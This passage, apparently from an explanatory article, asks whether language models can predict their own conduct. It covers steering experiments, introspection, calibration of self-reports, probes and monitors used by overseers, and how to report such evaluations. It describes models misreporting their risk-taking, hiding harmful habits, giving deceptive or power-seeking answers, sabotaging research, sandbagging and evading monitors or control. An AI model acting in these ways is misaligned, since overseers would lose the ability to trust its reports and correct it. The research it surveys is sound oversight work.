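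The researchers could also set a model's words against its actions by combining a direction *B* for behavior with a direction *S* for self-description:

$$v = \text{normalize}\bigl[(1-\beta)B + s\beta S\bigr], \qquad s = \pm 1.$$

β sets the weight on *S*, and *s* sets whether the two push in the same direction. With *s* = +1, reported and actual risk-taking moved together in 91% of cases. With *s* = −1, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, with individual models ranging from 69% to 89%. A model could therefore describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

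This is good evidence that a model's self-description can differ from its conduct, but it doesn't show how often that happens without steering. Kocielnik and colleagues studied single decisions, not long tasks, in small models, and asked for self-descriptions instead of probabilities. They didn't measure factual confidence, so the study can't show whether a model's confidence about facts is more closely tied to its answers than its self-description is to its conduct.

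A model's risk-taking may also have no single source that a self-description could capture. Directions built from a model's choices in one game, cards or balloons, kept only 7% of their effect in the other. If risk-taking in the two games is largely unrelated, "I am cautious" can't accurately describe both, even if the model's self-knowledge is good.

### Sensing a state and forecasting an act

Models seem to have some access to their internal activity. In 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested this by using steering to inject concepts into Claude models and asking whether they noticed an "injected thought" (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*; described in Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts*, 2026). To get a pattern for text in capital letters, for example, Lindsey recorded the network's activity on such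 text and subtracted its activity on a control prompt.

With this pattern injected, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never reported one. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

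Later work suggests models can often detect that something is wrong without identifying what. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" 75% of the time. In one setting, it answered yes 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, so some of its reports may come from a general tendency to say yes.

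Researchers disagree about whether this counts as introspection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the detection to a circuit that appears during post-training and suppresses the model's default answer of "No". But Singh and colleagues found that models couldn't reliably distinguish tampering with their internal activity from tampering with their input, which suggests that they detect anomalies in general. Shiller reviewed a year of such experiments in *LLM Introspection* (2026) and concluded that other factors could explain much of the apparent introspection in open models.

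Even reliable introspection of this kind wouldn't make a model good at predicting its conduct. An injected concept is present in the network when the model answers. Future conduct isn't. How often a model will do *a* across situations *x* is

$$\Pr(a) = \sum_x \Pr(x)\, q(a \mid x),$$

where Pr(*x*) is how often each situation arises and *q*(*a* | *x*) is how likely the model is to do *a* in it. The first depends on users and tools. The second depends on activity that will occur only when the model meets the situation. A person can likewise notice that they are angry now without knowing how often they lose their temper at work.

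The two abilities don't seem to improve together, either. The most capable models did best in Lindsey's experiments, but Blandfort and Pawar found no clear advantage for frontier models in predicting their own behavior. The studies tested different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Ignorance or misreporting?

A model may predict that it will never use a forbidden tool and then use it for several reasons. It may lack the information needed to predict its behavior, contain that information but not use it in the answer, give the approved answer out of habit, or have the information and deliberately give a false answer.

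A model can have information about itself that doesn't reach its answer, even without any intent to hide it. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied that anyone had injected a concept, but its middle layers contained a signal of the injection, which weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how models can introspect, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while the false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

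The evidence suggests that models mispredict their own conduct more from ignorance than from lying, at least about what is specific to each model. On *PropensityBench*, models failed to apply to themselves what they knew about AI agents in general, which is not knowledge about the particular model. According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, models that act deceptively often seem unaware of it, which Lindsey regards as a safety risk in itself.

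Blandfort and Pawar tried changing the models' incentives, but say this couldn't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting. Three experiments together would separate the two better. Researchers could train a probe to predict a model's later conduct from its internal activity as it makes a forecast. They could train the model to have two equally common habits, one harmless and one harmful, and ask it to predict both. They could also compare its forecasts when only accuracy matters with those it makes when admitting to the harmful habit would lead to retraining.

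| If the model... | Probe predicts its conduct | It predicts the harmless habit | It hides the harmful habit only when admitting it has a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| doesn't know | No | No | No |
| has the information but can't report it | Yes | No | No |
| gives the approved answer out of habit | Yes | Yes | No |
| misreports deliberately | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The probe would have to predict better than one trained on another model's activity during the same questions. Otherwise, it might only be detecting situations that tend to elicit the behavior from any model. A failed probe wouldn't prove that the model lacks the information, which could be in a form the probe can't detect.

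Under a threat of retraining, a model that knows nothing about its habits might still give lower numbers because it infers from the prompt that lower numbers are wanted. Researchers could mistake this for concealment. They should therefore check whether the model is better at ranking situations by how likely it is to misbehave when only accuracy matters. A model without that knowledge could change its numbers, but this wouldn't make its ranking more accurate. Researchers could also train a model to hide a known habit and test whether the whole procedure detects the concealment.

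## What can overseers infer from a model's prediction about itself?

Anyone who has to decide how far to trust a model, such as a developer or a government tester, can use its predictions about itself. They can accept finished work when the model's confidence is high and send cases to people when its confidence is low. Before deployment, they can also ask the model what it would do in situations too expensive or dangerous to stage.

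An ECE of 0.05 on trivia is an average over those trivia questions, so it puts no limit on how wrong the model can be about its software patches or its conduct. Calibration scores from factual questions therefore don't justify these uses, even though they are easy to get. Two examples with round numbers show how much harm relying on these scores can do.

### Accepting work the model is confident in

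Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and completes 30% of them. A copy of the model reviews each result, and the company accepts every result the copy rates at least 70% likely to be right. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour et al.) reports that ordinary reviews in its coding experiments rated 72% of failed patches at or above that threshold. Assume that the same share of the agent's failures pass, along with 80% of its successes.

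| | Accepted | Not accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Failures | 504 | 196 | 700 |
| Total | 744 | 256 | 1,000 |

Of the 744 accepted results, 504 (68%) are wrong. If the company had accepted everything without review, 70% would have been wrong. A manager who trusted the model's factual calibration would have expected at most 30% of the 744, or 223, to be wrong. The assumption that 80% of successes pass makes little difference, since 63% of accepted results would be wrong even if every success passed.

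In general, if *b* is the success rate, *H* the share of successes that pass and *F* the share of failures that pass, then the share of accepted results that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-b)F}{bH + (1-b)F}.$$

To reduce the share of accepted results that are wrong to 5% in the example, the review could let through only about 1.8% of the failures. A better agent would make the same poor review look good. If the agent succeeded 90% of the time and *H* and *F* stayed the same, only 9% of accepted results would be wrong, but accepting everything would give 10%.

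Sending the doubtful cases to human reviewers helps just as little here. Reviewers who check the 256 results below the cutoff will find 196 failures, about 17 more than if they had picked 256 results at random. They never see the other 504 failures. This sorting works better where discrimination is good, as it was for the refusal predictions in Gondil's study.

### Asking about rare acts

In the second example, a developer asks a model how often it would delete a customer's records without permission. It answers 0% but deletes them in 1% of runs. All its predictions fall in one bin, so its ECE is |0.01 − 0| = 0.01. That is lower than the best ECE in Gondil's study, 0.017. Yet over 100,000 runs the model will delete records 1,000 times.

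Expected calibration error (ECE) is poorly suited to rare events because it measures the gap between predicted and actual rates in percentage points. Predicting 0% when the true rate is 1% adds as much error as predicting 50% when the true rate is 51%. For harmful acts, the ratio between the rates usually matters more. Rates of 1% and 0.01% differ by less than one percentage point, but over 100,000 opportunities they produce about 1,000 and 10 harmful acts. If the true rate is 1%, predictions of 0% and 2% both give an ECE of 0.01, but only the 2% prediction would warn the developer.

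Averaging can also hide when the model is dangerous. Suppose a backup fails in 2% of runs, and the model deletes records in half of those runs and never otherwise. Its overall rate is still 1% and its ECE is still 0.01. The developer could fix this fairly easily, but only after learning that the deletions are linked to failed backups.

The Brier score has a similar weakness. If the true rate is 1%, a model that always predicts 0.01% has an expected Brier score of 0.0100, and one that correctly predicts 1% has 0.0099. The logarithmic score separates them better. For a true rate *p* and a prediction *q*, its expected value is

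$$-\bigl[p \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)\bigr],$$

which is 0.092 for the first model and 0.056 for the second (lower is better). A model that predicts exactly 0% gets an infinite penalty the first time the event happens. This is harsh, but a model that claims an act is impossible and then does it has made a serious error.

Overseers can instead run the model and count harmful acts. If the chance of a harmful act in each run is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so a model with a 1% rate has a 37% chance of showing none in 100 runs. It takes about 300 clean runs to rule out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence, and about 30,000 to rule out one in 10,000. Asking the model takes much less compute, but the answers are unreliable even when the act is common, as with use of the forbidden tool on *PropensityBench*. Blandfort and Pawar advise against treating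 "I would not" as reassurance.

Realistic tests also have limits. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models chances to sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The scenarios varied in the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the research was on the model itself and whether a user was present. An automatic grader flagged some runs as sabotage, but human reviewers judged every flagged run they sampled to be a false alarm.

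Souly and colleagues treat this as initial evidence that one of the models, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, isn't inclined to sabotage research. They warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident it wouldn't be caught, or when something else triggered it. More runs of the same scenarios wouldn't reveal that. When asked, the Claude models could also tell the sabotage scenarios from real use, though they mostly couldn't tell ordinary coding tasks in the same simulation from real use.

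Testing a model in similar situations can also be a poor way to predict its behavior in the situation that matters. Blandfort and Pawar had a language model write new scenarios resembling those in their tests, then measured how the tested models behaved in them. Results from this method, their most expensive, had an average correlation of only +0.14 with behavior on the original tests. The blackmail scenarios were an exception, at +0.56.

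### Correcting the numbers

An overseer with a record of past outcomes can rescale a model's confidence. In the first example, results above the cutoff were right 32% of the time (240 of 744) and results below it 23% of the time (60 of 256). If the overseer replaces the model's confidence with these two figures, the ECE on that record is zero. The figures still barely separate good work from bad, but the overseer can see from them that people need to check everything.

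Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, estimated what such a correction is worth. As in their later contractor game, each success earns *r* and each failure costs *c*, so the expected profit per job offered is

$$r\,bH - c\,(1-b)F.$$

If a success earns $1 and a failure costs $1, the company in the first example loses $264 on its 1,000 tasks, so it would do better to accept no tasks.

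The researchers then set the success rate at 50% and compared two ways of using GPT-4.1's estimates on short coding tasks. When its estimates were taken at face value, GPT-4.1 accepted every job and earned nothing on average. With the best cutoff, 97%, it earned about $0.10 per job, while a contractor with perfect self-knowledge would have earned $0.50. When the success rate was much lower or higher, even the best cutoff did no better than accepting jobs at random.

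These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Barkan and colleagues chose the cutoff using the actual results. A company would have to choose it from past tasks, which may not resemble new ones. If a correction sets every estimate to 30% and the next batch of tasks is harder, with a 10% success rate, the ECE rises from zero to 0.20. Someone therefore has to keep checking a sample of the work, including work that the model is confident about.

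### Paying for a harder review

A review that looks for bugs before giving an estimate takes more work, but it needs no record of past outcomes. In the coding experiments, it reduced the share of failed patches that received estimates of 70% or more, from 72% to 45%. The next table applies this result to the 1,000 tasks, again assuming that 80% of the successes pass.

| Rule | Results accepted | Accepted results that are wrong | Cost of review |
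|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | $0 |
| Accept 70% or more after an ordinary review | 744 | 504 (68%) | $230 |
| Accept 70% or more after a bug hunt | 555 | 315 (57%) | $520 |

The bug hunt keeps out 189 more failures than the ordinary review for an extra $290, or about $1.50 each, which is cheap if a bad patch takes an engineer an hour to find. Most of the accepted patches would still be wrong, though. The table also makes the bug hunt look slightly better than it is, because looking for bugs lowered the estimates for working patches too, so probably fewer than 80% of them would pass.

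Overseers could also compare several models' opinions, but when the three coding models made the same prediction before the work, they were mostly wrong. Their agreement was more informative with the bug-hunting prompt, when they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those, up from 13%.

An overseer can also ask for an estimate before the work and another after it, then use the lower one. Compared with an ordinary review alone, this reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude Opus 4.5. The bug hunt still had the lowest ECE.

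### Asking about other models

The easiest way to improve predictions about conduct is to ask the model what capable AI agents in general would do, which takes no more effort than asking about the model itself and removes much of the flattering bias. When Blandfort and Pawar gave only a description of the situation, answers about agents in general had an average correlation of +0.16 with the model's behavior, compared with +0.04 for answers about the model itself.

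A model ranks situations differently when asked about itself than when asked about AI assistants in general, so an overseer can't turn its forecasts about itself into the general ones by correcting for a fixed bias. Because the general forecasts describe AI assistants as a group, they also give little warning about a model that is unusually dangerous.

Other models' average behavior in the same situations predicted a model's behavior much better than the model's own predictions did. That average reached about 69% of the correlation that a perfect predictor could have achieved, while the model's own predictions from the exact test items reached 27%. When a model's behavior can't be measured directly, Blandfort and Pawar recommend using either a similar, already measured model or the generic-agent question.

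But overseers can use a similar model's behavior to predict a new model's only if someone has measured the similar model in the situation of interest. A situation that is too dangerous or expensive to stage for one model is probably too dangerous or expensive to stage for the others. The method also fails when models behave differently from one another, as they did when choosing which airline rules to break. It is most useful for a new model that closely resembles its predecessors and will do the same kind of work.

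### Reading internal activity

Overseers can also skip the model's words and look at its internal activity, as Ashok and May did with the probes that predicted refusals. They took a target accuracy of 90% and let a probe make a prediction only above the lowest confidence cutoff *q* that met this target on a separate set of validation prompts:

$$\frac{\text{correct predictions with confidence} \ge q}{\text{all predictions with confidence} \ge q} \ge 0.9.$$

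If no cutoff met the target, the probe made no predictions. This approach comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that gives limits on error without assuming the model's own probabilities are right. Ashok and May's limit is that a prediction on a new prompt will be correct with at least the chosen probability. It holds only if the new prompts are exchangeable with the validation prompts, meaning roughly that the two sets could be shuffled together without changing their statistical properties.

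The 90% is better treated as a target than a guarantee. The standard conformal theorem assumes a different cutoff, one based on the distribution of errors over all the validation prompts. A cutoff that just reaches 90% on one set of prompts can fall short on the next by chance. When the probes predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B would break a required JSON format, their accuracy fell as low as 84%.

How often the probes made a prediction also varied widely between tests. They made one for 83% of prompts in the refusal test, 44% and 15% in two tests of declining unanswerable questions, and about 4% when predicting whether the model would be unsure of its answer. An overseer would need another method for the remaining prompts.

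Ashok and May report that a warning system built on the probes reduced successful jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules) by 91%. Attackers also look for prompts unlike those the defender has seen, and the limit on error no longer applies to such prompts.

A limit on average error has the same weakness with rare events as ECE. If a model does something harmful in 1% of runs, a probe that always predicts "no harm" is right 99% of the time. It meets a 90% target but misses every harmful act. An overseer needs to know what share of rare acts the probe catches and how many false alarms it raises.

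A probe can also catch a failure too late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested probes for detecting when a model gets stuck in a loop as it writes. On Mistral, the probes detected 99% of the failures, but they gave a warning before the loop began less than half the time. On Apertus and Llama, the warning came before the loop more than half the time. Late detection is enough for discarding a bad answer, but it is much less useful if the agent has already deleted a file.

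Companies already monitor models' internal activity, though not as their only safeguard. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that starts with probes, followed by a model that reviews activity, two stages of automated investigation and a human response. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

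Lindsey says the company wants them anyway because more of a model's thinking may take place without appearing in its written reasoning, which makes reading its output less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A self-prediction is also output, so overseers who rely on it face the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

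### Should overseers keep asking?

Asking a model about itself takes little effort, and the answer is sometimes informative. For example, the GPT-4.1 models' ratings of their own harmfulness largely matched their behavior. When Vaugrante and colleagues asked the misaligned models open-ended questions about their goals, some answers were deceptive, hostile to people or about seeking power. A developer who got such answers would have good reason to investigate.

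An admission is usually stronger evidence than a denial. Suppose 10% of models are harmful, half of the harmful ones admit it, and 1% of the harmless ones wrongly say they are harmful. If a model says it is harmful, the chance that it is rises from 10% to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 85\%.$$

In a made-up example, a model's answer that it is harmless lowers the chance that it is harmful only to about 5%. In Weckauff and colleagues' experiment, three of the six harmful models gave answers denying that they were misaligned. Overseers can therefore use self-reports to choose which models to investigate, but shouldn't treat a model as safe because it reports being harmless.

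Self-reports could also improve. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a system that can look up records of its past behavior could describe itself accurately without introspection. Training can help too, though it may change the behavior the model is learning to predict.

But a model that can better predict which tasks it will complete may also be more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues argue that such a model could gain resources more efficiently, underperform on a test by a chosen amount, or avoid attempts to escape control that would fail and expose it. In their simplified calculations, current models' self-predictions were already accurate enough to raise some of these risks noticeably. Newer models were mostly no riskier when general ability was held fixed. The calculations relied on ordinary coding problems, which are a poor substitute for evading a monitor.

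Overconfidence offers some protection against deliberate underperformance, because an overconfident model that aims for a middling score will score well below its target. This protection depends on the test including questions the model can't answer, so Barkan and colleagues recommend that tests used for regulation include extremely hard ones. They also point out that future models may learn from published research that models tend to be overconfident, and correct for it.

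This makes it safer to correct a model's confidence from outside than to train the model to know itself better. An overseer who rescales the model's confidence estimates gets better calibration without giving it to the model. But an agent that sees its own results may still learn to correct itself, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly did when it began to turn down more contracts.

### What an evaluation should report

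A single calibration score leaves out most of what an overseer needs to know, so an evaluation of a model's self-predictions should report at least the following.

| Item | What to report | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Target predicted | The exact event, how the researchers judged it, and whether the prediction was for one run or a rate | Using a trivia score to vouch for software work |
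| Base rate | How often the event happened, and in how many runs | Treating 100 runs without a harmful act as proof that the rate is zero |
| Calibration | ECE and Brier score, beside the scores for always predicting the base rate; for rare acts, also the predicted and actual counts | Trusting a model that says 0% because its ECE is 0.01 |
| Discrimination | AUROC, and the shares of successes and failures that pass the cutoff in use | Trusting a filter that accepts good and bad work alike |
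| Cross-model control | How well other models' predictions or measured behavior predict the same events | Mistaking general knowledge about AI assistants for self-knowledge |
| Fresh context | Whether the model made its prediction and acted in separate conversations | Counting a statement that influenced the behavior as a forecast of it |

Evaluators should also report the model version, instructions, tools and reasoning setting, since changing any of them can change the model's behavior. After such a change, overseers need to measure the behavior again and collect new predictions from the model.
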